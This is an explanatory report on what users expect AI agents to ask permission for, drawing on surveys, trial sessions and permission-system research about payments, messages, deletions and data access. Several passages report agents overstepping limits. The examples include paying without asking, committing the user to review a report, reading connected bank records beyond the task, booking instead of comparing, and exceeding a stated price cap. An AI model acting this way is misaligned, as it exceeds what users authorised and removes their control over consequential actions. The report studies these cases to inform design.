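# User expectations about which AI agent actions require explicit permission

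## What it means for an agent to need permission

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions in software, such as sending a message, buying a ticket, deleting a file or changing a setting. A chatbot can draft an email, but a person then decides whether to send it. An agent with access to the mail account can also send the email, so someone has to decide, beforehand or at the moment of sending, which actions it may take on its own. People rarely do this explicitly when they hand over a task. They assume that the agent will take some steps without asking and check with them before others, and this assumption may become apparent only when the agent gets a step wrong.

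Suppose a user types "clear out my inbox and sort out Friday's trip" to an agent with access to their email, calendar, travel accounts, payment card and bank. To do this, the agent might archive old newsletters, permanently delete some messages, reply to a colleague, pay for a ride to the airport, change the phone number on the airline account because the old one no longer receives security codes, and read bank records to see how much the user can spend on the trip. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a scripted day of email, travel and banking that included actions similar to most of these.

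### Three questions about one action

*Task authorization* is whether the user's instruction requires or covers the action. *Permission preference* is whether the user wants a kind of action to run automatically, to run only after the agent asks, or never to run, whatever the task. *Technical access* depends on the accounts the user has connected and the rules of the services behind them. For one imaginary user, the answers might look like this.

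| Action | Does the task cover it? | This user's preference | Does the system let it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old newsletters | Yes | Allow | Yes |
| Delete messages for good | Unclear: "clear out" could mean archive or delete | Ask | Yes |
| Reply to a colleague, agreeing to review a report | No | Allow, for replies in general | Yes |
| Pay for the airport ride | Yes | Ask | Yes |
| Change the airline account's phone number | Arguable | Never | Only with a code sent to the old phone |
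| Read bank records | No | Never | Yes |

The ride is the clearest mismatch because the trip requires it, but this user still wants to see the price before the agent pays. Yan uses the same case to distinguish the two standards, since an agent that pays immediately stays within its task but ignores the user's preference.

The colleague's report is the opposite case. Promising a day's work is not part of clearing out an inbox, even though the user is happy for the agent to send replies unchecked. An action that the agent takes or proposes beyond its task is *overreach*.

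The agent can read the bank records because the user connected the account earlier, perhaps to pay bills, and the connection still works. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish what an agent may technically do from what its user intended, because an agent can respect every boundary the system enforces and still do more than anyone asked. Yan calls the bank case data overreach because the agent only looks at the records. Yan's example of action overreach is an unrequested phone call to the airport.

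An agent can overreach in quite small ways. *HINTBench* (2026), a set of test cases for agents that go wrong without any attacker, includes an agent that books a hotel when the user wanted it to compare three, and another that sends a rejection email when the user wanted a draft. A separate category covers agents that break a limit the user stated, such as one that books a room for 1,200 yuan when the limit was 800.

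An agent's access may also be too limited for the task. If sorting out the trip means taking a later flight and the fare does not permit changes, the user's consent does not let the agent change the booking. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. Users may raise a price cap they set, but no approval overrides a company's business rule.

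### Allow, ask and never

A permission preference is "allow", "ask" or "never", which Yan's participants saw as "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never". "Allow" lets the agent proceed without checking with the user. "Ask" holds the action until the user decides, and "never" blocks it without asking the user.

Someone who answers "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance, for all payments or all deletions, has made a *standing rule*. Only "allow" and "never" settle the decision in advance. "Ask" postpones it until the agent proposes a particular payment. The system then shows a *permission prompt*, a question that the user answers by allowing or denying the action before it runs. What people approve at the prompt can differ from what they said they wanted when asked about similar examples beforehand, and Yan compared the two.

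Rules can also conflict. Booking the ride spends money and gives a driver the user's address. If the user allows spending but wants to be asked before the agent shares information, one rule allows the booking and the other requires permission. Yan's software applies the stricter rule.

A user's answer to a permission prompt can apply to more than the action being requested. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, describes menus like those on mobile phones, with the options "Always", "Once" and "Never". "Once" applies only to the current request, while "Always" also sets a rule for future ones. A denial is harder to interpret. A user who refuses to let the agent open a file of passwords may be ruling out only that file, or any approach that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues argue that people need a way to tell the agent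 which they mean.

Under *automated review*, a model decides which actions run immediately and which go to the user for approval. This reduces the number of prompts, which helps because users give prompts less attention as they become frequent and familiar, a decline researchers call *approval fatigue*. The drawback is that the model makes some of the decisions instead of the user.

A company can instead write one policy for everyone who uses its product. Michael and Roesner give the example of a policy that blocks passport details from every website except those of recognised airlines. This policy does not suit travellers who book through a specialist agency or those who never want the details shared with anyone. Michael and Roesner argue for user-level permissions because the correct setting depends on the person.

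### Prompts, clarifying questions and later review

Agents also stop to consult the user for reasons that have little to do with permission. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks in simulated everyday apps, gives the example of a user who wants to return a shirt and buy a larger one. If the order history holds several shirts, the agent has to ask which one to return. If the larger size has sold out, it has to report that the plan has failed and get a new one. If the price has gone up, the agent has only one way to proceed, but it should get approval first because the stakes are higher. Only this last case calls for a permission prompt. For Friday's trip, "which airport?" is a clarifying question and "pay $35 for this ride?" is a permission prompt.

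An answer to a clarifying question gives the agent information but may not authorize it to act. A user who replies "the 6 a.m. flight" has identified a flight but may not have agreed to buy it at today's price. For each value that an action relies on, such as a fare, Wang and colleagues' system separately records whether the value is current and whether the user has authorized it. If the user capped the fare at $100 and the airline now quotes $120, the quote is current but unauthorized. The agent must then show the user the $20 excess and obtain a new limit before booking.

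In their system, approval covers only the action and consequences the user saw. In another of their examples, using a $500 non-refundable certificate for a $348 fare forfeits the remaining $152. Agreeing to the fare does not cover that loss, so the loss needs separate confirmation.

Another form of control is review after the fact, in which the user checks what the agent archived, sent and paid for, and corrects any mistakes. Salerno and colleagues describe it alongside two forms of oversight that come earlier, setting limits in advance and following the agent while it works. A review on Friday evening is soon enough to restore the archived newsletters, but too late to recover messages the agent has permanently deleted.

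### What the user can take back

*Reversibility* means how fully, and with how much difficulty, someone can undo the effects of an action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three strict conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must be able to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Archiving a newsletter easily meets these conditions. Permanent deletion fails unless a backup exists. The reply to the colleague fails because the colleague has read it, even if the user can delete the message.

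When an action can't be undone, a later action may still compensate for it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions that can be offset in this way, such as a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation message, from irreversible ones, such as deleting an account's archives or completing a financial settlement. Some actions get harder to undo as time passes. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) classifies the effects of actions on a phone, based on work with specialists at a technology company. Its examples include a message that the sender can retract for two minutes and an order that the buyer can cancel before shipping but must return afterwards. The airport ride probably belongs here too, if the company charges a fee once the driver has set off.

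Waghmare and Sufi stress that reversibility does not replace the other questions, because an action that somebody can compensate for may do serious harm first. The user can restore the old phone number in a minute, but by then the airline may have sent security codes to the wrong phone. Reading bank records is a harder case because it changes nothing in the account that the user could restore. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software puts any action that could send data out in the most serious class, unless every destination is on an approved list. This rule addresses leaks, but it doesn't help a user who objects to the agent reading the records at all.

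### Why people leave the limits out

An *unstated constraint* is a limit the user left out of the instruction but would insist on if asked. In the inbox example, the user might want the agent to keep receipts. In the trip example, they might not want it to tell a client why Friday won't work.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) starts from the observation that speakers rely on shared context and expect listeners to infer the rest. Someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not mean current projects or files without a backup, and someone who asks it to forward an email thread to a new vendor does not mean to share the internal comments about pricing. Most people would find it odd to spell out these limits to a human assistant, and they talk to an agent in much the same way.

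Users leave out other limits because they never pictured the step where those limits would apply. Someone asking for a flight and a ride had no reason to imagine the agent stuck on an airline's login page because the login code went to a phone they no longer used. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide a full instruction into a goal, a context and constraints, where the constraints cover permitted actions, rules for access and approval, and whatever the agent must preserve. They note that users may lack the time or specialist knowledge to supply all of these.

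Even a more careful user could not list every exception to "clear out", because any message in the inbox could be one. "Don't delete anything important" would cover them all, but the agent would still have to decide what counts as "important". Huang and colleagues would call this an ambiguous constraint, one open to several readings, as distinct from a missing constraint, which does not appear at all. An agent can find an ambiguous constraint in the text and ask about it, but it would have to look elsewhere for a missing one, for instance at a folder labelled "tax".

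A user's silence about an action does not forbid it either. The user did not say that the agent may open the emails, but it would be absurd for the agent to ask. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that people often state or imply in their instructions what they are willing to let an agent do.

The definition is also hard to apply because it depends on what the user would have insisted on if asked, and usually nobody asked. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts check that each hidden requirement in their test scenarios was a shared expectation and not its author's personal preference. This is a reasonable substitute for asking the user about limits nearly everyone holds, such as not destroying the only copy of a file. It cannot settle cases like the passport details, where sensible people want different things,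 so methods for inferring limits have to use information about the particular user.

### What each kind of study can measure

Studies of these expectations measure different things. Opinion surveys record stated attitudes, and interviews add people's reasons. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 to see whether a wider group recognised the same patterns, and both parts rely on self-reports. Asking participants to decide on hypothetical requests, as Wu and colleagues did for data access, comes closer to a real choice, but a wrong answer has no consequences for the participant. In a *simulated-agent session*, also called a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden researcher plays the agent while a participant gives it tasks, so researchers can observe reactions to an agent that doesn't exist yet. Records of use show what people allowed and denied, but usually not why.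 An experiment like Yan's can show the effect of a permission design by giving different groups different designs for the same actions. Hers used a simulated day in which no real money moved.

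## What opinion surveys say about payments and other consequential actions

Most polls about AI agents concern shopping. In the sixth round of its international survey series, Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asked more generally about permission in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten respondents preferred a system that asks before it acts, even if asking makes it slower.

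The mention of speed makes the answer more informative, because few people would turn down a check that had no drawbacks. But permission requests also take effort to answer, and someone who picks "ask first" in a survey doesn't then have to answer ten prompts about one trip.

The Collective Intelligence Project describes the sample as stratified and representative, with 1,000 participants from around 70 countries. That averages about 14 people per country, too few to compare countries, and the summary compares only regions. The summary also paraphrases the question and gives a single figure for all the settings together. People may well answer differently about money than about family logistics, since a wrong calendar entry is usually easier to fix than a wrong transfer.

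Respondents wanted a say before AI acts and help after it makes mistakes. Among people who use AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error, and three-quarters said automatic refunds were very important when AI causes a financial mistake.

The organisation developed this round alongside a public forum on AI agents, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in November 2025 with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies. Unlike respondents to an ordinary poll, the forum's 503 participants, from the United States and India, received balanced briefing material, questioned experts and talked in small groups before giving their opinions. *People Shaping AI*, from the lab, reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if the design included safeguards, such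 as approval before the agent finalises an action. A permission prompt could therefore make these participants willing to delegate tasks they would otherwise have kept.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the same results and adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them rather than inferring norms from location or language. Neither summary gives percentages, so it is hard to tell how many participants held these views or how much approval changed their minds.

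### Surveys about buying

The purchase surveys give percentages that vary widely, and most of the sponsors sell something related to the answer. Zeta (reported by the payments news site The Paypers) and Croud (2026) sell marketing services, Signicat (reported by IT-Online) sells identity checks, and SEON (reported separately by The Paypers) sells fraud prevention. Gartner (2026) is a research and advisory firm, as is Forrester, which published *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*. The largest survey is from the consultancy Accenture. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of a purchase people would hand over to an agent. The table gives each question as the sponsor or the news report paraphrases it.

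| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta, in The Paypers | 2,000 US adults who use AI for shopping, 2026 | Would you let AI buy holiday gifts within a budget? | 9% without reviewing each purchase; 50% if they approve each one first; 40% prefer to complete purchases themselves |
| Wright and colleagues | 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, 2026 | How much of a purchase would you delegate, within limits you set? | 32% the choice of product, with approval before payment; 9% the whole purchase |
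| Gartner | 322 US consumers, January 2026 | Would you let AI make the purchase decision in this category? | At most 11% in lower-stakes categories, such as household supplies |
| Signicat, in IT-Online | European consumers, 2026 | Would you trust AI to make a purchase? | 19% for a small, low-value one; 8% for a high-value one |
| SEON, in The Paypers | 2,026 US adults, October 2026 | Are you comfortable with an agent using your card details for a purchase you requested? | 50% uncomfortable |
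| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada, surveyed in April | Are you comfortable with an agent paying autonomously, if you can set spending limits and rules in advance? | Three-quarters uncomfortable |
| Croud | 2,000 US consumers, 2026 | Are you open to AI buying for you without explicit approval in at least one category? | 69% yes |

Zeta's answer options come closest to the permission preferences "allow", "ask" and "never". On that reading, half of these shoppers want the agent to ask first, and most of the rest don't want it to buy gifts at all. The match is loose because "I prefer to complete purchases myself" is milder than "never".

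In the same survey, some 77% of respondents would not give an agent their card details and address to make purchases, yet 59% would let AI buy gifts, with or without approval. At least 36% of all respondents must therefore be willing to let AI buy gifts but unwilling to give it the details it needs to pay and arrange delivery. Perhaps they pictured typing in the card number themselves at the end, or answered each question on its own without thinking through how such a purchase would work.

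The 32% in Accenture's survey would let an agent choose a purchase but want to approve the payment themselves. In their scenario, the user sets a budget and preferences, the agent chooses the best option, and the user checks it before approving payment. One example request in the report is for a family holiday under $2,000 and ends "I'll check and approve it." Only the 9% would let the agent start and finish a purchase alone, and even they would set boundaries first.

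Gartner's question concerns who decides what to buy, which is separate from who makes the payment. A person could choose a brand of detergent and let an agent pay for it. Gartner's respondents were more willing to let AI narrow the options, at 31% for household supplies, but that figure doesn't show how many would accept payment without a prompt once they had chosen the product.

SEON's wording isolates the payment itself, because the user has already requested the purchase. Half of respondents were still uncomfortable with the agent using their card, so their objection cannot be that the agent exceeded its task.

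### Why 69% and 9% can both be true

Croud's 69% is probably so much higher than the 9% that both Zeta and Accenture found mainly because it includes anyone who would let AI buy things "in at least one category". A respondent who would let AI reorder washing powder and nothing else counts towards the 69%, as does one who would let it buy everything.

The share of people who would allow unapproved purchases in at least one category depends on how much the groups who say yes to each category overlap. Suppose a survey covers five categories and 20% of respondents would allow unapproved purchases in each. If the same people say yes every time, 20% are willing in at least one category. If each answer is independent of the others, the figure is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If nobody says yes to more than one category, it is 100%.

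In practice, people choose more than one category, as Croud's respondents clearly did. ConsumerAffairs, a consumer news site, reports that half of the respondents were comfortable with AI buying in three or more categories. If this refers to the same kind of purchase, then 50% chose at least three categories and a further 19% chose one or two, so respondents chose at least 1.69 categories on average (0.50 × 3 + 0.19 × 1). If there were ten categories, for instance, an average of at least 17% of respondents would have chosen each one. The true average could be well above this minimum, but the headline figure is consistent with 17%, which is close to what Signicat found for a small purchase.

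Zeta asked only about gifts, an unusually personal purchase that is almost by definition about relationships. Wright and colleagues found that people delegate choices that feel like a chore but keep those tied to identity or relationships, even when the choice is simple. One participant in their interviews would let an agent buy detergent and rice but wanted to pick the hotel room and airline seat. In Croud's survey, by contrast, people could say yes with the category that bothered them least in mind, and ConsumerAffairs notes that groceries and household essentials attracted the most trust.

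However, the type of purchase cannot explain the whole gap. In Accenture's figures, full autonomy was most popular for recurring services such as insurance and utilities, at 12.5%. For the other four types of purchase, which included groceries, it ranged from 7.0% to 8.6%.

The answer options also matter. Zeta offered approval of each purchase as a middle choice, and half of respondents took it. Some of them might have accepted unapproved purchases if the only alternative had been to do the shopping themselves. An earlier Zeta survey, from May 2026, provides weak evidence for this. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 43% of parents in that survey would let AI shop with a set budget, nearly five times the figure from the later survey. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, but both questions included a budget, so the budget alone can't explain the gap.

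Spending limits don't reliably reassure people either. Forrester's respondents could imagine setting limits and rules in advance, but three-quarters remained uncomfortable. Financial IT's *Almost Half of UK Shoppers Would Trust AI to Shop* reports more openness in research by the payments company Adyen, where 44% of UK shoppers were open to AI handling everything, including the final purchase, once they had set a budget, features and brand. The Independent's *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them* reports that 32% in the same study wanted to be able to review and cancel the purchase after the AI had made its selection. Someone could give both answers, since the agent can go ahead with a purchase that the shopper still has the right to cancel.

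People's willingness to let AI spend without authorization depends on the amount. A YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, conducted with the card network Visa, found that 42% were at least somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them. Of those, 81% would not be comfortable with it spending more than $100 without authorization, and 48% would not allow more than $25. If everyone else would allow nothing, about 8% of all respondents would accept a purchase above $100 without authorization (19% of 42%), and about 22% would accept one above $25 (52% of 42%). These estimates are close to Signicat's 8% and 19%, although Signicat surveyed Europeans and its question did not specify dollar amounts.

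The difference between the samples makes the gap harder to explain, if anything. Zeta surveyed only people who already use AI for shopping, compared with just 39% of Croud's wider sample. One would expect Zeta's experienced users to be more willing, yet their figure was lower. The wording of the questions therefore has to account for more than the whole gap.

The sponsor's influence is harder to measure. ConsumerAffairs cautions that Croud commissioned the research itself and that its press release gave neither detailed field dates nor a margin of error. A marketing agency benefits if brands believe that AI will soon do the buying, while a fraud-prevention company benefits if they worry about it. These interests may affect which figure sponsors emphasize more than they affect the answers. For example, Accenture advises companies on AI, and its report opens with the finding that 74% of consumers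 would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase. The same page reports that 9% would let it shop autonomously.

The figures rise again when a survey asks only whether people are interested, which commits them to very little. In late 2025, PYMNTS, which publishes research on payments, asked 2,299 US adults about an assistant that notices needs and acts on them from start to finish. At least somewhat interested were 69% for groceries and meal planning and 66% for managing bills. The payments company Ecommpay got a much lower figure when it asked European consumers which AI shopping features they found attractive. Only 13.8% chose having the AI complete a purchase, even with their approval, though half of Zeta's respondents would permit roughly the same thing. People can tolerate a feature without finding it attractive, and Ecommpay's list also included price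 comparison and discount hunting, which were far more popular.

The figures around 10%, rising to perhaps 20% for small amounts, are the better guide for a designer choosing a default for one particular purchase. Croud's result instead suggests that most people may have some kind of purchase they would hand over completely, so a single setting for all payments would suit few of them.

### Age, sex and country

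In two surveys, Millennials were more open to AI making purchases than either Generation Z or Generation X. SEON found that 34% of Millennials were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, compared with 47% of Generation Z, 52% of Generation X and 65% of Baby Boomers. In Adyen's UK results, 49% of Millennials would let AI make purchases, compared with 41% of Generation Z and 42% of Generation X. YouGov combined Millennials and Generation Z, so its results can't show whether the two differ. Together, 48% of them were likely to let AI buy for them, compared with 33% of Baby Boomers.

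In SEON's survey, 56% of women and 43% of men were cautious about an agent using their card. In Germany, a survey published by the payments company Unzer found that 41% of men and 32% of women thought they were likely to use AI shopping assistants. The YouGov results suggest that men and women differ more in how much they would let an agent spend than in their enthusiasm for the idea. While 12% of both men and women were "very likely" to use an agent, 25% of men and 12% of women among likely users would allow purchases over $100 without authorization. The men were also keener on some safeguards. For example, 65% of them wanted real-time spending notifications, compared with 51% of the women. Perhaps they saw notifications as a substitute for approval, but the survey does not test this.

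Comparisons between countries are less reliable, because surveys of the UK alone give different results. Croud (2026) reports that 56% of UK consumers were open to AI buying for them in at least one category, compared with 69% in the United States. Adyen's UK figure is 44%. In a five-country survey covered by CMOtech UK, 31% of British respondents were comfortable with AI shopping agents, the lowest share, while Spain had the highest at 48%. The UK figures differ by 25 points across surveys, more than the 17-point gap between Spain and Britain within a single survey. Comparisons are useful mainly when they use the same question, and on that basis British consumers look relatively cautious. They also showed the strongest preference for approval before purchase in the five-country survey.

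The Global Dialogues results offer some evidence about trust but little about permission. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that 31.9% of respondents in Asia trusted AI companies, alongside lower trust in government, and that Europe showed the reverse. It also states, without giving figures, that the oversight people ask for often varies with the kind of institution their society trusts. African and Middle Eastern respondents combined moderate trust in AI with a strong wish for human oversight, so a regional trust score would be a poor basis for deciding how often an agent should ask for permission.

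The same round found that 53% of people aged 18 to 35 use AI tools daily, compared with 42% of older adults, and that urban residents use them more than rural residents. These figures do not show whether young or urban people are more comfortable with an agent acting without being asked.

### Messages, accounts and private data

Payments are the only consequential action that these surveys cover well. SEON's survey provides the best evidence on private data. When asked what they would share with an agent, 38% of US adults chose their location, 34% their calendar, 34% their purchase history and 15% their financial information, while 32% would share nothing.

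Two-thirds of Americans indicated that they would not share their calendar with an agent, but the question named no task that needed the data. They might well answer differently if the agent were planning a trip for them. Answers also vary with interest in using an agent. Among YouGov's likely users of shopping agents, half would share past purchases and spending patterns, and only 16% would share nothing. In this group, 45% of men and 28% of women would share their location.

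Two results in Accenture's report bear on whether people want agents to send messages for them. About a quarter of people who use generative AI at least weekly wanted an agent to help manage real-life interactions, including communicating on their behalf. Among all consumers, 74% would instruct an agent to carry out specific tasks, such as negotiating deals and resolving complaints, which almost always require sending messages. The samples and questions differ, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Still, people might mind less if an agent writes to an airline's complaints department than if it writes to a colleague. Neither result shows whether people expect to read a message before the agent sends it.

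The surveys cover account changes only indirectly. Signicat asked what would make people more comfortable with AI opening a financial product for them, and 39% said keeping final approval, while 32% said being able to override the AI at any point. The other 61% did not necessarily accept going without approval, since some of them may not want AI to open the product under any conditions. In the PYMNTS survey, 69% were interested in an assistant that manages subscriptions. This could include cancelling a subscription or reminding the user about a renewal, and the figure does not separate the two. Surveys about shopping provide even less evidence about deleting emails or files.

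### Comfort is not the same as expecting a prompt

Of the half of SEON's respondents who say they are uncomfortable, some may want the agent to ask before it uses the card, and others may want it never to have the card. Those two groups need different designs. Forrester's three-quarters figure has the same ambiguity. Only a survey with separate options for "ask" and "never", like Zeta's, can show how many people are in each group.

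People can also be comfortable with an agent acting for them and still expect it to ask first. Someone who is relaxed about an agent booking a ride may assume that it will show the price first, as most apps do, while someone who dislikes the idea may assume that it will pay without asking. The surveys here mostly ask what people would like, allow or trust. To measure expectations, a survey would have to describe a task and ask what respondents think the agent will do next.

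A preference for being asked first doesn't specify how often the agent should ask. In Unzer's survey, 64% of German respondents said the buyer must confirm every step before a purchase is complete. For the airport ride, this could mean confirming the final price once, or confirming the pick-up point, type of car, card and fare separately.

Most respondents are also judging something they have not used. SEON found that 68% of US adults use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, but many of them probably mean a chatbot, since the Global Dialogues round found that almost nobody delegates financial tasks to AI. Respondents who do have an automated purchase in mind may be picturing a limited one, such as the Amazon feature ConsumerAffairs describes, which buys a product when its price falls to a level the customer has set and then allows 24 hours to cancel. People who picture that feature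 are agreeing to something different when they say yes to "buying without approval" than people who picture an agent free to choose the product, the shop and the price. The survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues did reach people who work with such tools.

Many people also doubt that they could answer a prompt well. In SEON's survey, 43% were not confident they could judge whether an agent's request was legitimate. The figure was 61% among Baby Boomers, who were the most uncomfortable with an agent using their card. The people most likely to want a prompt may therefore be among those who find it hardest to answer.

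## What users and developers say in interviews and trial sessions

Most survey respondents had to imagine an agent. In a trial session, a participant watches one work through a website and can say whether it should have asked permission before it reached the payment page. Trial sessions and interviews involve too few people to show how common a view is, but they are better at showing where in a task people want the agent to ask, and why the same person wants this in some cases and not in others.

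### Twenty sessions with a simulated agent

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate websites and apps as a person would, by clicking and typing. The study took place at Apple, and all the participants worked there. The researchers reviewed nine agents announced in 2024 and 2025, drafted a list of what a designer of such an agent has to consider, and interviewed eight designers, engineers and researchers about the draft. One of the 21 items on the finished list is high-impact actions, which covers how the agent signals a risk, grades the impact and gets permission to proceed. The interviews were about what a designer should consider, so they do not show which actions should need permission.

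In one set of user sessions, twenty employees each typed instructions into a chat window and watched a cursor carry them out on a website. They could press a button to interrupt the agent at any time, and they learned only at the end that it was a researcher in another room. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sessions lasted 90 minutes.

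Half the participants used a vacation-rental site and half used Apple's online shop. The researchers designed the tasks to cause problems. On the rental site, the participant wanted a trip to Springfield, a name that several towns share, and in a later task the agent picked the wrong dates. In the shop, the agent searched repeatedly for a yellow tablet that the shop didn't offer. When the participant wanted advice about a warranty, the agent opened a chat with customer service.

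The paper's main text describes six tasks per participant, but the appendix lists five for each website. Only the rental list includes a payment, and only the shopping list includes a customer-service chat. If the lists are right, about ten people watched the agent approach a payment and about ten watched it contact someone. The other participants' views on each action would be hypothetical, like survey answers, because they hadn't watched the agent attempt it.

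### What participants wanted to approve

Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask permission before doing anything irreversible. One wanted it to ask before pressing the "buy" button for something they couldn't cancel. They might not have needed the same prompt for a booking with free cancellation.

The customer-service chat unsettled a participant who wanted advice about the warranty and thought the agent was about to start a voice call. They would have preferred the agent to explain that a specialist was available and ask whether this was a good time. The task arguably covered contacting someone, but the participant still wanted to choose when, which nobody could infer from the instruction.

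The strictest rule in the study also concerned steps with social risks, such as communicating with someone. For these steps, participants wanted the agent to hand control back to them even if they weren't there to take it, which would sometimes leave a task unfinished until they came back. For low-risk steps, they could imagine an agent that made decisions while they were away and told them afterwards.

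Participants disagreed about account and payment details. One wanted the agent's plan to flag every step that would change personal information, create an account, log in or make a payment, so that they could approve each one. Another wanted no interruptions while the agent logged in and added a payment method, and would step in just before the final click. Both would get a prompt before paying for the airport ride, but if the airline account also needed a login and a new card, the first would expect two more prompts and the second would find them a nuisance. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many participants held each view. Salerno and colleagues cite evidence against leaving all confirmation to the last step. The 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred to confirm intermediate steps, since an early mistake can otherwise spread through the task.

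The amount of money mattered too, as it did in the YouGov survey. One participant thought people would let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked correctly a few times, but would hesitate over expensive items. On this view, permission also depends on experience with the agent, which the YouGov question left out. The participant was guessing about other people, though, after a single session with the simulated agent.

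When discussing private data, participants talked more about what the agent could access than about individual actions. One wanted to grant access to types of data in advance, as people do when a phone app requests access to their contacts. Another would bar the agent from their health app, a "never" in this report's terms. A third wanted a separate approval before a browser agent could turn on the microphone. Participants saw the value of letting an agent look up missing travel dates in their calendar, but they wanted control over that too.

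Some participants suggested approving a plan before the agent started, so that a single approval could replace several prompts and the user could do something else. Others thought a plan was worth reading only for a long, unfamiliar or risky task. Once a plan was approved, participants wanted to know when the agent departed from it, particularly if the agent was buying something.

### Familiar websites and silent assumptions

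When participants wanted to be involved depended on familiarity as well as risk. One participant had never registered a new bus card and would have wanted the agent to go through it step by step, even though they did not consider the task high-stakes. Participants broadly agreed that they would delegate more freely on an interface they knew well.

One explanation is that people who know a website can picture the steps that a short instruction involves. Someone who has registered ten bus cards knows whether the process asks for a home address, and means "register my card" to include that step. A first-time user agrees to the result without knowing what it requires. The shopping group worked for the company whose shop they were using, so many of them probably knew the site. New customers might want more prompts than these sessions suggest.

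Expectations also depended on the purpose of the task. A participant with an exact sequence in mind expected to give one instruction and hear back at the end. Another, imagining a trip to a country they didn't know, wanted the agent to suggest options and work through them together. This second kind of task needs more conversation, but most of it would be clarifying questions rather than permission prompts.

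The ambiguous tasks tested how people react when an agent fills in a missing detail without telling them. Some participants were happy for it to guess. One compared it to a personal assistant, who would know which city their employer was in and book accordingly. Others objected even though the agent had only opened a page. One worried about being taken to one product without learning that the other existed. Hiding the choice does more harm here than guessing wrong, because a user who doesn't know about the alternative has no reason to correct the agent.

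One participant in the shopping group accepted one of the agent's assumptions but rejected another, based on how much the possible outcomes differed. They were fine with the agent making a choice that had little effect on the outcome, but thought picking between two entirely different products was too big a decision for it. Another participant wanted to see the agent's reasoning wherever it had made a decision, but did not want to hear about a page with only one button to click. These views suggest that the agent should make the smaller choices without stopping to ask, and show the user where it made them.

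Such a notice helps only if the user reads it. Participants generally agreed they would not watch an agent closely in everyday use, since that would use up the time they hoped to save. One pointed out that the interrupt button doesn't protect a user who isn't looking at the screen. This is an argument for having the agent pause before consequential actions rather than relying on the user to interrupt it.

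People may react differently to a real agent than to a simulated one on a test website. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The files were invented and the email account was a test account, but the agent's actions were real. After each of five tasks, students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask first. They most wanted to be asked before the agent emailed a professor (4.65), and they trusted it least with that task (3.10). Some students were unhappy that the agent had acted without a preview even when they rated the result as a success, which Pochampally and colleagues call "delegation regret".

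They conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect. Their evidence is that students reacted less strongly to a higher-stakes task, in which the agent only identified the file to hand in for a grade and looked for missing materials. But the student would still have had to submit the file, so students may have been calmer because the agent left the final step to them. Only the email task involved contacting anyone, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of another person seeing the message. It does support Cheng and colleagues' finding that people want a say before an agent writes to someone for them.

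### Classifying actions by impact and reversibility

Cheng and colleagues drew on the classification in *From Interaction to Impact*, an earlier Apple study, to choose tasks with financial and social risks. The study's researchers drafted that classification after looking at screenshots from two existing collections of phone tasks. Twelve specialists in language models, AI safety and interfaces then revised it over four one-hour workshops. To focus the discussion, the researchers asked the specialists to imagine a voice assistant acting while their hands and eyes were busy, and to decide which actions would need explicit confirmation.

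The specialists added effects on other people, which the draft had left out. They also replaced a category for how often people perform an action with one for what happens if the action is repeated. The final version has ten general categories, divided into 35 specific ones.

| General category | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | What the person is trying to do, such as buy, communicate or change a setting | Changing an account's privacy settings |
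| Impact on the interface | What changes on the screen | Switching to dark mode |
| Impact on the user | Changes to knowledge, assets, habits or privacy | A purchase that lowers a balance |
| Impact on other users | What others receive or lose, and how they see the user | Sharing a contact's details without consent |
| Reversibility | What it takes to undo the action | Restoring a deleted account |
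| Rollback effects | What remains after undoing it | An edit that stays in the document's history |
| Idempotency | Whether repeating the action changes the result | Pressing "Save" twice |
| Statefulness | Whether the effect depends on circumstances | A bank login that triggers extra checks abroad |
| Execution verification | Whether the user can tell that it worked | Turning off garden watering by phone |
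| Impact scope | Whether effects are immediate, lasting or delayed | A screenshot that shows card details |

Some of these categories matter for permission even when an action looks harmless. A user can approve turning off the watering and learn from the water bill that it stayed on. An agent that pays for a ride, gets no confirmation and tries again may pay twice, so one approval should not automatically cover a second attempt.

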